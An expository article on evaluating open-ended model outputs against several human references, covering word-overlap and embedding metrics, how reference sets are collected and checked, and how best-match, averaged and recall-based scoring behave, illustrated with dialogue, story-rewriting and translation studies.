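# Calibrating judges of open-ended text with several human references

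## Why one reference misjudges open-ended text

Reference-based evaluation grades a model's answer to a prompt by measuring how close it comes to a good answer that a person wrote in advance. Researchers in machine translation, image captioning and question answering have long used this method because it is cheap and repeatable. It works best when the prompt has one right answer. A request for a story, for advice or for the next line of a conversation has many good answers, and a comparison with just one of them will fail most of the others. A natural remedy is to collect answers from several people, compare the model's answer with all of them, and use the differences among the human answers to set how much the model's answer may differ.

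A *reference* is a valid human-written answer to a prompt, used for comparison. A *candidate* is the answer being evaluated, usually a model's. A *judge* is whatever scores the candidate or gives a verdict on it, whether a formula that counts shared words or a language model instructed to grade. The *valid set* is all the answers to the prompt that competent people would accept. Nobody has the whole valid set for an open prompt, and a single reference is a sample of size one from it.

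Prompts with many valid responses are the normal case for a chatbot. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had a model sort short English queries that users had typed to GPT-4, a different model, by whether they allow one valid response or several. It classed 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed. The three-to-one ratio is rough because the sorting was automatic and left out long prompts, but open-ended prompts would still be common even if the ratio were far off.

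### The emergency call

*Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from dialogue. A caller tells an emergency operator, "I would like to report a break-in." The model must write the operator's next line, and the single reference is "When was this break-in?" But the operator could just as well ask "Was anything stolen?" or "Is anyone hurt or injured?", or promise to send someone. These replies share almost no words. Researchers call this the one-to-many problem, since one prompt has many valid replies and a single reference gives only one of them.

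The simplest judges count words. Precision $P$ is the share of the candidate's words that also occur in the reference, recall $R$ is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the candidate, and the usual summary is their harmonic mean,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The table applies this to two of the good replies and to an invented bad one that a real operator wouldn't give. "Break-in" counts as one word.

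| Candidate | Good reply? | Words in common with "When was this break-in?" | $P$ | $R$ | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is anyone hurt or injured? | yes | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Was anything stolen? | yes | was | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.29 |
| When was this song released? | no | when, was, this | 3/5 | 3/4 | 0.67 |

The bad reply, the question about the song, scores much higher than the good ones. Counting longer runs of words makes this error worse. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) describes BLEU as the most widely used metric in machine translation. BLEU typically counts runs of one to four words. The bad reply shares two two-word runs with the reference ("when was" and "was this"), and the good replies share none. The scores also depend on which good reply someone happened to write as the reference. If the reference were "Is anyone hurt or injured?", then "When was this break-in?"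 would itself score zero.

The same reversal occurs across many pairs of answers, not only in a contrived example like this one. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) sorts answers to school and undergraduate questions into eight classes. One class, "alternative-correct", holds answers that are right but differ from the reference in substance, and another, "invalid", holds plain mistakes. Across pairs with one answer from each class, three word-overlap metrics gave the correct answer the higher score only 36% to 40% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance. Presumably a wrong answer to a quiz question often reuses the reference's vocabulary, while a different right answer need not. A language model helped to write the candidate answers in that dataset, so the exact percentages may not hold for answers from real use.

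Gupta and colleagues point out that in dialogue, comparison with a single reference can also favour models that give bland replies such as "I don't know", because these replies consist of common words, which match by chance. The errors of a one-reference judge can therefore systematically favour dull writing, so they need not cancel out over a large test set.

### Different aims and different wordings

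Two good answers can say the same thing in different words, as with "Was anything stolen?" and "Did they take anything?" Their writers may also have wanted to say different things, as with "Was anything stolen?" and "Is anyone hurt?"

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, separated differences in content from differences in wording experimentally. They asked crowdworkers for sets of replies to the same prompt and told them either to vary the content or to keep it the same, while encouraging varied wording in both cases. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", one set runs "Not much", "It was pretty dull", "Very little, it was uneventful". The other includes "Pretty much everything", "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?" The first set makes one point and the second makes several. Word-overlap measures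 could not reliably tell such sets apart. This is roughly what one should expect, because people who say something different nearly always use different words, so low word overlap can reflect a difference in content or only in wording. Measures built on neural networks did better, and human raters did much better than either.

Yi, Deng and Hu (2020) make the same split for image captions in *Improving Image Captioning Evaluation by Considering Inter References Variance*. They use "different descriptions" for captions that describe the same part of a picture in different terms, and "different concerns" for captions that describe different parts of it. Given a picture of a man throwing a stick for a dog, one person may write about the dog and another about the man, and neither has made a mistake.

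A metric that recognises paraphrase is the obvious fix for word counting, and it handles differences of wording fairly well. Zhang and colleagues motivate their metric, BERTScore, with the reference "people like foreign cars". Word-overlap metrics score "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the latter means the same as the reference. BERTScore runs both sentences through a language model, which turns each word into a list of numbers (an embedding) that depends on the words around it. It then pairs each word in one sentence with the most similar word in the other, so "imported" can match "foreign". Averaging the similarities in each direction gives a precision and a recall, which are combined into an $F_1$.

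A better measure of meaning would not stop "Is anyone hurt?" from being marked down against the reference "When was this break-in?" The two questions mean different things, so even a perfect detector of sameness of meaning would correctly report a low similarity. The mistake is to infer that an answer is bad because it means something different from the reference. Yi and colleagues make the same criticism of BERTScore, which copes with different descriptions but still penalises different concerns.

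Yotkova and colleagues' metric tends to give low scores to "alternative-correct" answers, which are right but differ from the reference. It rewrites the question and each answer as a statement, then uses a model trained on logical inference to estimate how far the reference's statement implies the candidate's and the reverse. They applied it to human-labeled answers from three language models. On a scale of 0 to 100, answers that reworded the reference averaged between 71 and 80, depending on the model. Alternative-correct answers, which made up between a tenth and a quarter of each model's answers, averaged between 27 and 32. That is below incomplete answers for all three models and below plainly wrong answers for one of them. On the main benchmark, the metric still put alternative-correct answers above invalid ones 73% of the time, against under 40% for word counting, so sensitivity to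 meaning does help with the ordering. But the low scores mean that any cutoff strict enough to exclude wrong answers would also exclude many right ones.

A language model judge can in principle recognize that an answer different from the reference is also acceptable, but seeing the reference may still make it stricter. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that supplying the worked solution seemed to cause some extra rejections of correct answers, possibly because the judge treated the solution as a template and rejected other valid phrasings.

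### From arithmetic to stories

How much harm a single reference does depends on the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) orders eight types of task by how checkable their answers are, and its examples show that a small change in a question can move it along this scale. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one right answer, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has about twenty, all equally checkable. "How many divisors does 196 have?" has one right result (nine) but several ways to reach it, so a judge can be strict about the result but not about the working. The hardest answers to check are those to riddles and to requests for advice on what to buy for Mother's Day.

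Automatic checkers make mistakes even on closed-ended tasks such as mathematics. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four widely used programs that check mathematical answers. Xin gave them rewrites of correct answers that were equivalent by construction, such as the same expression with a full stop after it. The programs accepted between 54% and 95% of these rewrites. The failures all concern form, so better software can fix them without a second human opinion.

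Tasks that rework a given text come next. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, call these "directed" generation, because the output is a constrained transformation of the input, and contrast them with open-ended generation, where the input only narrows down what may follow. Translation and grammar correction are both directed. For example, "She suggested me to go" can become "She suggested that I go" or "She advised me to go", but there are few other options. *Natural Language Generation* (2025), a survey, notes that valid translations of a sentence mostly share a meaning, while valid replies in a conversation can differ in meaning. Summaries fall in between, since two people may reasonably disagree about what mattered in a document. As tasks become more open, valid outputs differ in aim as well as wording, so a metric that recognizes paraphrases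 helps less. Measurements by Chitale, Shetye and colleagues (2026), in *One Reference or Many?*, fit this order, with translation at the bottom, captions in the middle, and stories and dialogue at the top.

The aim of a text is harder to separate from its wording when the task is open-ended. People may disagree, for example, about whether two riddles about the moon are really the same riddle. Jain and colleagues showed annotators pairs of responses and asked whether the two were meaningfully different. The annotators' labels matched 99% of the time for questions with one right answer, but 74% of the time for creative writing.

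A task's place on the scale is also only an average over its prompts. Gupta and colleagues observe that in ordinary conversation, "Would you like to dance?" leaves less room for variation than "What did you do yesterday?" A judge that applied the same strictness to all dialogue would be too lax on the first question or too strict on the second, and quite possibly both.

### Rejecting good answers and accepting bad ones

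A pass/fail judge can fail a valid answer, which is a *false rejection*, or pass a bad one, which is a *false acceptance*. Loosening the judge reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) counted both errors on 141 answers to factual questions, of which human annotators judged 115 correct and 26 wrong. Exact matching against the reference list failed 48 of the correct answers, or 42%, and passed none of the wrong ones. A looser rule, which passes any answer that contains a reference, failed only 19 correct answers but passed 2 wrong ones.

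False rejections may not lower every score equally, so they can distort comparisons. Feng and colleagues used exact-match labels to choose among rules for converting a model's stated confidence into a probability of being right. They scored each rule by the mean squared gap between that probability and the label. The chosen rules beat the model's raw confidence by 0.239 when scored with exact-match labels, but were worse by 0.103 when scored with human labels on the same answers. Exact matching errs by rejecting correct answers, so it favours whichever rule assigns lower probabilities to correct answers with unusual wording. On a second batch of questions, the loss shrank to 0.017, with an interval that includes zero, so it is unclear how large this effect usually is.

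Changing the pass mark cannot by itself fix a judge with one reference. In the emergency-call table, a pass mark of 0.5 fails both good replies and passes the song. Lowering it to 0.2 lets "Was anything stolen?" pass, but the song still passes too. No pass mark gets all three right, because the song scores higher than both good replies. A second reference can fix some of this. If we add "Is anyone hurt or injured?" and the judge scores each candidate against the closest reference, a new candidate, "Is anyone injured?", scores 0.75 instead of zero, which puts it above the song's 0.67.

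Once the order is corrected, someone still has to set the pass mark, and using the same one for every prompt works poorly even in arithmetic. One of the checkers that Xin tested accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the right answer was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer from 10,000 upwards. Whether 10,001 should pass for 10,000 depends on whether the question asked for a count or an estimate, but the fixed tolerance is the same for both.

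For open-ended text, the corresponding problem is deciding how strict a judge should be on each prompt. Several people's answers to the same prompt offer some evidence of how strict to be. If nearly all of them respond to the invitation to dance with some form of yes or no, a candidate far from all of those answers is suspect. A candidate's distance from people's accounts of yesterday is weak evidence of its quality if those accounts have nothing in common. Research on dialogue, grammar correction, captioning and language-model judges has produced separate parts of a procedure for using this evidence, but no published method appears to combine them all.

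## Collecting several valid references

A reference set is a small sample from the valid set. To make one, researchers choose writers, word the instructions, decide how many texts to request, throw out careless work and have other people check what remains. Each step can change how much the references differ. If researchers use those differences to set a judge's strictness, a distortion in them will make the judge too strict or too lax.

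### Writers and instructions

In *What Comes Next?*, Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) use *production variability* to mean how much people's answers to the same prompt differ. They measured it in four existing datasets and warn that the way each was collected may have affected the result. One of the four is DailyDialog++, which Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*. The table adds the dialogue replies that Gupta and colleagues collected and TimeTravel, a set of rewritten stories from *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (Qin, Bosselut and colleagues, 2019).

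| Dataset | Task | Writers | New references per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT-14 subset | translating a sentence into German | ten translators, one text each | 10 |
| ASSET | simplifying a sentence | ten crowdworkers, one text each | 10 |
| TimeTravel | rewriting a story's ending | crowdworkers | 3 or 4 |
| WritingPrompts | writing a story | users of a Reddit forum | 5 to 92 |
| Gupta and colleagues | continuing a conversation | one crowdworker, four replies | 4 |
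| DailyDialog++ | continuing a conversation | two or three staff annotators, one to three replies each | 5 |

The choice of writers determines whose answers count as normal. Giulianelli and colleagues point out that one could collect references from a single person to evaluate a personalised system, or from a group that is poorly represented in existing data. It also matters whether the writers can see each other's work. They can on the Reddit forum, which may be why the stories varied less than the dialogue replies. One prompt there calls for entries in a fictional history book that all fit together.

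Instructions to annotators can rule out valid answers. Sai and colleagues told their annotators to avoid short generic replies such as "Okay" and "Sure", and to write at least eight to ten words. The rule makes sense for collecting informative replies, but "Sure" is a good answer to "Would you like to dance?", and a judge that relied on such references might have no examples like it. The annotators seem to have ignored the rule when it didn't suit the conversation. When one speaker in DailyDialog++ has to take a business call, the human replies that Giulianelli and colleagues quote include "Sure! Go ahead." and "Okay! Please."

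The examples given with the instructions can strongly affect what people write. Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki (2017) tested this in *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection* by paying crowdworkers to paraphrase sentences, mostly questions about university courses, and changing one feature of the task at a time. In the standard version, the sample paraphrases changed both the words and the structure of a sentence, and 74% of the workers' paraphrases kept the original meaning. When the samples changed only words, 90% did, but a score for how many word sequences were new fell from 68 to 55. Neither paying a bonus for originality nor dropping bonuses altogether made a substantial difference. The workers apparently copied the kind of change they saw in the samples, so examples that all vary in the same way may keep the references from showing how people naturally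 vary.

### One answer each, or several from one writer

Gupta and colleagues showed each conversation to one worker and asked for four diverse replies. This is convenient because the worker has to read the conversation only once, but someone who must write four different replies will pay attention to how different they are. Giulianelli and colleagues think this partly explains the high variability of DailyDialog++, where annotators also wrote more than one reply, and they caution that it might inflate diversity artificially. Independent writers might vary less, because each may settle for the first reply that comes to mind, or more, if they interpret the conversation differently. Giulianelli and colleagues did not test any of these possibilities.

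The closest test is by Jiang and colleagues, who compared workers who wrote one paraphrase per sentence with workers who wrote two. Diversity did not differ significantly (scores of 65 and 68). They had worried about the opposite effect, that a second paraphrase would resemble the first. However, a paraphrase has to keep the meaning of the original, so a writer can vary only the wording. Someone who writes four replies to a stranger's remark can also vary the aim, which leaves more room to make the replies deliberately different. The inflation is plausible for open-ended prompts, but nobody seems to have measured its size.

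Suppose 80% of people would accept an invitation to dance. If four people each write one reply independently, at least three will accept about 82% of the time, so the references will usually show that most people say yes. One writer asked for four different replies will probably write an acceptance, a refusal, an excuse and a joke. This set is better for matching, because a candidate that makes an excuse has a similar reference, but it is worse for measuring how much people's replies vary, because the distances among the four replies mostly reflect the request for variety.

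An untested compromise would be to ask several people for one answer each, and to request a second, different answer only after they have submitted the first. All the answers could be used for matching, but only the first ones would be used to measure the spread. This requires recording who wrote each answer and in which order. Doing so takes almost no effort during collection, but the information may be impossible to reconstruct afterwards.

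### Filtering and checking

Gupta and colleagues discarded the replies of workers who consistently wrote very little or finished very quickly. Filtering by worker makes sense because careless work is concentrated in a few people. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 7% of the workers wrote a quarter of the incorrect paraphrases, and the best 30% made no mistakes. But other people still have to read the texts, because speed and length are crude signs of quality, and the usual way to catch bad workers, adding questions with known answers, fails when a prompt has no single right answer.

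Sai and colleagues had a separate group of annotators verify every reply in DailyDialog++, correct it where necessary and then validate it again. Gupta and colleagues checked a sample of 100 conversations. For each one, raters saw the original reply, one of the new replies and an irrelevant distractor in random order, and rated each for appropriateness on a five-point scale. Anyone who gave the distractor a high rating was evidently not paying attention, so the researchers dropped those ratings. The raters found 92% of the new replies and 95% of the originals appropriate or very appropriate, and 5% of the new replies and 3% of the originals inappropriate.

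An error rate of 5% sounds harmless, but it applies to each reference and a prompt has several. If the bad replies fell at random, the share of prompts with at least one bad reply among the four new ones would be

$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 0.19.$$

The real share is probably lower, since one worker wrote all four replies to a prompt and bad replies tend to come from the same workers. Still, Gupta and colleagues score a candidate against whichever reference is closest to it, so one bad reference can give a similar bad candidate a high score. With this scoring, checking a sample of the references only estimates the damage, and someone has to check every reference to repair it.

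The same annotators can also write deliberately bad answers, which are useful later for finding out what a judge wrongly accepts. Sai and colleagues collected five replies for each of more than 11,000 conversations that borrow words from the conversation but don't fit it. In one conversation, a speaker boasts of doing 30 push-ups a minute, and the other doesn't believe it. The first speaker asks "You mean 30 push-ups?" and the other answers "Yeah!" A valid next reply is "Start your timer, here we go", while an invalid one begins "Push up the window". Two other annotators checked each of the invalid replies and removed or changed any that were borderline, and another person made a final check.

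### Rewritten endings in TimeTravel

TimeTravel is a good case for studying human references because the task leaves some freedom, but not too much. In one of its five-sentence stories, Pierre loves Halloween, decides to be a vampire and gets a black cape. Someone changes the second sentence so that he decides to be a werewolf, and the ending then needs a brown sweater instead of the cape. The task is to make the story coherent again with as few edits as possible.

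Qin and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers write the changed second sentence, which had to stay on topic, fit the opening sentence and make at least one of the last three sentences untenable. A second group checked that the change met these conditions and then minimally edited the ending. If the change failed the check, they rewrote it, and a new worker edited the ending. Workers needed more than 5,000 completed tasks on the platform and an acceptance rate of at least 99%, and they had to pass a three-item trial. They earned $0.24 for a changed sentence and $0.36 for an ending, so a changed sentence with four endings cost $1.68 in wages. Qin and colleagues describe screening the workers but no separate check of each finished ending.

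Each story in the development set has three new endings, and each story in the test set has four. These count as multiple references only if they respond to the same changed sentence, which they seem to do. *Unsupervised Editing for Counterfactual Stories* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2021) reports 1,871 changed sentences in each set, one per story. The sample entry in *Dataset and code for "Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation"*, hosted by ecosyste.ms, also has several endings for one changed sentence. The original paper instead lists 5,613 changed sentences for development and 7,484 for testing, the same as its numbers of endings. These totals are exactly three and four times 1,871, so its table presumably counts a changed sentence again for each of its endings.

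That sample entry also shows how much writers can differ under tight instructions. In the original story, Neil visits Limerick, sees a beautiful sight and admires "the large and lovely River Shannon". The changed sentence makes Limerick the ugliest city he has ever seen. One writer makes the river "small and lonely" to match the city. Another adds only "However" and keeps the river lovely, as an exception to the ugly city. Both rewrites are valid, even though they contradict each other about the river.

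Qin and colleagues then had crowdworkers rate endings by 14 versions of early GPT models, along with human endings for the same 100 stories. Two workers rated each ending on three questions, using a three-point scale. Human endings averaged 2.52 for respecting the changed sentence, while the best model averaged 2.07. Human endings averaged 2.55 for staying close to the original plot, but some models trained on human rewrites averaged up to 2.69. These models often stayed close to the plot by keeping the old ending and ignoring the change.

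Word-overlap metrics gave high scores to this copying. One of the trained models got a BLEU score of 80, while the human endings got 65. Across 800 endings, BLEU had a correlation of 0.68 with the ratings for plot but −0.18 with the ratings for respecting the change. For ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order, the correlations were 0.75 and −0.14. BERTScore's correlation with the ratings for respecting the change was positive, but at 0.11 it was too weak to be of much use. More references would not obviously help, because every minimally edited ending shares most of its words with the original, and so does a copy. The negative correlations may depend on which models are in the sample. Chen and colleagues found a positive correlation of 0.26 between BLEU and human ratings of coherence with the changed story. A classifier they trained to check whether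 an ending follows from the story, without using any reference, reached 0.47.

Girard and Piccardi (2026), in *DTO*, correct for copying more directly. They take a model's ending $\hat{y}$, the human rewrite $y$ and the original ending $x$, and subtract one similarity from another:

$$\Delta = M(\hat{y}, y) - M(\hat{y}, x),$$

where $M$ is any similarity metric. A copy of the original scores badly on this measure, as it should. But a valid ending can score badly too. The "However" ending from Limerick is closer to the original than to the "small and lonely" version, so with the latter as the reference its $\Delta$ would be negative. A fairer standard would be the $\Delta$ that human endings themselves get when other human endings serve as references. Girard and Piccardi don't compute this. They treat the three endings per story as three separate test items, which turns a dataset with several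 references back into one with single references.

### References from language models

Human references are expensive, so one shortcut is to have a language model write additional references. In *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 rewrite one human reference in ten ways, for example by changing the sentence structure, using synonyms or making the tone more formal. Another GPT-3.5 model judged that 94.6% of the rewrites kept the original meaning.

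For Chinese–English translation, the rewrites raised agreement with human ratings from 0.145 to 0.194 for BLEU and from 0.356 to 0.368 for COMET, a metric that learns from human ratings. These figures are Kendall's tau, a correlation based on how often two scorers put a pair of items in the same order. Metrics for summaries and image captions mostly improved as well. The larger gain for BLEU makes sense, since BLEU can't recognise paraphrases and COMET largely can.

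Removing the rewrites that had changed the meaning made almost no difference to these correlations. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because they score each candidate against its closest reference, so bad rewrites rarely get used. That seems right for translation, where most candidates are attempts at the same meaning. Relying on this would be risky for a judge that faces more varied mistakes, for the reason given above about bad human references. One of the ten instructions was to change the tense, which would often be an error in a translation.

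The more serious limitation is that a rewrite keeps the aim of the original. A model can rewrite "When was this break-in?" as "What time did the break-in happen?", but it should never produce "Is anyone hurt?" if it follows the instructions. Ten rewrites therefore add only new wordings of the same aim. They would also be a poor measure of how much valid responses vary, because they will be similar however open the prompt is. A judge whose strictness was set using them would reject most of what other people might say.

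A model can instead write new answers to the prompt. *DRE* (2025), a paper on dialogue evaluation, does this for two datasets with too few human replies. GPT-4 reads the conversation and one existing reply, writes five diverse good replies and five misleading bad ones, and then revises them. These replies can in principle differ in aim, although the existing reply may influence them. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether the model's replies cover a narrower range than replies from five people.

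Older evidence is mixed. Giulianelli and colleagues found that the models they tested varied less than people in translation and simplification. Ten translators rendered "reacted cautiously" in six different ways, while ten samples from a translation model all used the same German phrase. In dialogue and stories, the models varied more than people, though in dialogue this was often because their replies were inadequate. To the man with the business call, the model replied, "You don't need a business call. You need a friend". These were small models, sampled freely, and a current model asked for five diverse replies may behave quite differently. DailyDialog++ could be used to test this by having a model write five replies to each conversation and measuring how often a human reply closely matches one of them, compared with how often it closely matches one of a set of other human replies. Until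 someone does this, machine-written references are safer as additional texts to match against than as evidence of how much people vary.

### Quality against quantity

A fixed budget can buy a few excellent references or many ordinary ones. *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (Zouhar and Bojar, 2024) studies this trade-off on a small English–Czech dataset with four human translations of each text. Two came from standard agencies, one from a high-quality agency, and the most expensive one from translation scholars. The table gives Kendall's tau between metric scores and human ratings, averaged over six metrics. The costs are relative prices that Zouhar and Bojar assumed, added together when several translations are used.

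| References (scores averaged where there are several) | Relative cost | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker standard agency | 1 | 0.129 |
| Better standard agency | 1 | 0.141 |
| High-quality agency | 2 | 0.154 |
| Translation scholars | 3 | 0.147 |
| Better standard agency and high-quality agency | 3 | 0.166 |
| All four | 7 | 0.166 |

The scholars produced the best translations but not the best references. They often restructured sentences to sound natural in Czech, while the machine translations stayed close to the English. For the headline "Three Scottish students named among Europe's best", the scholars' version begins with Europe's elite and puts the students at the end. A good machine translation scored 10 BLEU against it and 100 against another good human version. A reference has to resemble the answers a judge will see, and a brilliant but unusual one may not.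 The scholars' versions may become more useful as machine translations become more natural, and Zouhar and Bojar expect this to happen.

Two well-chosen references did as well as all four at less than half the assumed cost, although one can identify the best pair only after seeing the results. When Zouhar and Bojar drew references at random from a larger pool that included translations edited by other people, agreement rose up to about seven references per sentence and then hardly changed. The edited versions were often better references than the original translations, even when the editors were not professionals. Editing is a cheap way to improve matching, but an edited text keeps most of the first writer's choices, so it is weak evidence of how differently two people would answer.

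Translation constrains the writer heavily, so the number seven may not carry over to advice or stories. The case for ordinary references is probably stronger there, because a judge needs examples of acceptable answers as well as excellent ones. With a fixed budget, collecting more references per prompt also means covering fewer prompts. Zouhar and Bojar cite an earlier translation study in which 100 to 200 sentences with six or seven references each, or 600 to 1,400 references in total, were about as informative as 3,000 sentences with one each. That study used BLEU to evaluate whole translation systems of an older kind. A judge that must pass or fail individual answers depends more on having several references per prompt, because extra prompts can't show how much valid answers to this one differ.

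## Scoring one answer against several references

Let $y$ be a candidate, $r_1, \dots, r_n$ the references for its prompt, and $d(y, r)$ any measure of how similar two texts are, such as the $F_1$ of shared words or BERTScore. With one reference, the candidate's score is $d(y, r_1)$. With several, we must combine $n$ comparisons into one score. (A language-model judge can also read all the references at once, which raises separate questions.) Each way of combining the comparisons rests on an assumption about the valid set, and a method that suits translation can fail badly on conversation.

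### The closest reference or the average

The two simplest options are to keep only the best match or to average all the comparisons:

$$s_{\max}(y) = \max_j d(y, r_j), \qquad s_{\text{avg}}(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} d(y, r_j).$$

They can disagree even on an easy case. The table shows $F_1$ scores, based on shared words, for two replies to the emergency call against three valid references.

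| Candidate | "When was this break-in?" | "Is anyone hurt or injured?" | "Was anything stolen?" | Best match | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is anyone injured? | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| When was this song released? | 0.67 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.31 |

As before, the best match ranks the good reply first, but the average ranks the song first. The good reply has a low average because, like any sensible reply, it asks only one of the three questions. The song gains a little because it shares the word "was" with a second reference.

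Scoring a candidate by its best match assumes that valid answers can differ widely, so a candidate needs to resemble only one reference. It also assumes that each reference is good enough to justify a high score on its own. A valid answer unlike all the references still scores poorly. Averaging the scores across references assumes that valid answers cluster around a common centre and that better answers are closer to it.

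The second assumption fails when references differ in aim. Vázquez and Torres (2026), in *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks*, trained a small language model to turn formal descriptions of a message into sentences, and averaged each sentence's similarity to all the references for its description. In a dataset of restaurant descriptions, where the references are near-paraphrases, scores were about the same regardless of the number of references. In two datasets with more varied references, scores fell as the number of references grew. One description in those datasets, a plain goodbye, has 5,394 references, including "You have a good day too" and "Thanks for using our system today!", and no single goodbye can resemble them all. These scores come from different descriptions, and those with the most references also tend to be the vaguest, so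 the number of references may not itself be the cause. Either way, an average of 0.3 can be poor for one prompt and excellent for another.

In translation, where valid answers do have a common centre, it hardly matters whether the best match or the average is used. With Zouhar and Bojar's four reference translations, agreement with human ratings was 0.165 for the best match and 0.166 for the average. BLEU did marginally better with the best match (0.137 against 0.134), while all three neural metrics did better with the average. For one version of COMET, the best match of four references (0.182) did slightly worse than the best single reference (0.185), and the average did slightly better (0.189). This may be because a low BLEU score often reflects only a different choice of words, so ignoring it loses little. Every score from a neural metric may be informative, and averaging would cancel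 some of the errors.

### Best-match scoring in dialogue

Gupta and colleagues ran the most direct test of the best match on open-ended text. They cut 1,000 dialogues into 6,740 contexts, collected four new replies for each, and kept the original reply as a fifth reference. For 100 contexts, they gathered five candidate replies: one from a retrieval system, which picks a reply from its training data, three from neural networks that write their own, and one from a crowdworker. Five workers rated each candidate's appropriateness from 1 to 5. After dropping workers who agreed poorly with the others, Gupta and colleagues measured how well 11 automatic metrics matched the ratings, first with the original reply alone and then with the best match among the references.

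The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and range from −1 to 1. BLEU-2 counts matching sequences of up to two words, METEOR aligns the words of the two texts, and the last two metrics compare embeddings.

| Metric | One reference | Several references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.025 | 0.208 |
| METEOR | 0.106 | 0.225 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.072 | 0.220 |
| Greedy Matching | 0.131 | 0.237 |
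| Vector Extrema | 0.192 | 0.279 |

All 11 correlations rose, and most of the metrics had been close to useless before. In one example, a diner asks for the check, and a model replies, "sure, i'll grab it and be right with you." Human raters gave this a 5, but it gets a BLEU-2 score of only 0.03 against the original reply, "ok, how was everything?" Adding the new references, which include "i'll be right back with it", raises the score to 0.33.

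Even so, the highest correlation in the table is only 0.279. A judge that correlates this weakly with human opinion would often score the worse of two replies higher. Using several references made these metrics informative about dialogue, but not reliable enough to pass or fail a single answer.

Gupta and colleagues then scored the models on the whole test set, along with human replies taken from the new references. This table compares the human replies with the best model on each metric.

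| Metric | Human, one reference | Best model, one reference | Human, several references | Best model, several references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.051 | 0.066 | 0.164 | 0.106 |
| METEOR | 0.059 | 0.072 | 0.146 | 0.112 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.168 | 0.209 | 0.350 | 0.304 |
| Vector Extrema | 0.482 | 0.512 | 0.613 | 0.619 |
| Greedy Matching | 0.680 | 0.717 | 0.756 | 0.765 |

Human replies appear worse than those of 2019 neural networks when scored against one reference, but they rank first on every word-overlap metric when scored against several. On the two embedding metrics, the simplest of the three networks still narrowly beats them even with several references, so Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that human replies consistently rank above the models' with multiple references is not quite true.

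Another reason to discount the human lead somewhat is that one worker wrote all four new replies to a context, so a human candidate drawn from them is scored against three references by its own author. People repeat themselves even when asked for variety. For example, two of the new replies to the diner begin with "i'll", promise to bring something promptly, and share the words "it" and "right". The correlation study seems less affected, because its human candidates seem to have come from a separate round of collection.

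The correlations rose steeply until there were three to five references and levelled off at about eight. Adding a reference can raise a candidate's maximum score but never lower it, so scores also rise for every candidate, including dull ones. A pass mark set with one reference will therefore be too lax with five.

### Recall over references

Several references also make it possible to measure whether a model can produce the variety that people do. Given $m$ outputs $y_1, \dots, y_m$ for the same prompt, Gupta and colleagues find the output closest to each reference and average the results:

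$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i d(y_i, r_j).$$

A model that only asks the caller "Is anyone injured?" matches one of the three references above and gets a recall of $(0 + 0.75 + 0)/3 = 0.25$. If it can also produce "Was anything taken?", the closest-match scores for the three references become 0.29, 0.75 and 0.67, and recall rises to 0.57. For a single output, recall equals the average from the previous table. Averaging over references works so badly on conversation because it in effect scores one answer on how well it covers all the references, a standard that should apply to a whole set of answers.

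To test the measure, Gupta and colleagues had workers mark which of a model's replies to a context were appropriate and then rate how much the replies differed in meaning. Recall based on BLEU-2 had a Spearman correlation of 0.205 with these ratings. Measures that ignore the references did worse. The share of distinct two-word sequences had a correlation of −0.128, and a measure of how little a model's replies overlap with one another had a correlation of −0.153. Those measures reward any variation in wording, including nonsense. Recall goes up only if the new output resembles something a person wrote.

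### When another reference does harm

Each added reference gives both good and bad answers another chance of a match. Suppose a particular good answer has a 30% chance of closely matching any one reference, and a particular bad answer has a 2% chance. If the references are independent, the chance of at least one match among $n$ of them is $1 - (1 - p)^n$, where $p$ is 0.3 for the good answer and 0.02 for the bad one.

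| References | Good answer finds a match | Bad answer finds a match | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

As references are added, the good answer's chance of a match soon levels off near its maximum, while the bad answer's chance keeps growing, so the gap between them starts to narrow. The number of references at which this happens depends on the two invented probabilities, but it will happen eventually if bad answers have some chance of a match and the threshold for a match stays fixed.

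A reference can cause this problem without being wrong. If someone adds the vague but acceptable "When was this?" to the emergency references, the question about the song contains all three of its words. The song question's best match then rises from 0.67 to 0.75, which ties it with "Is anyone injured?"

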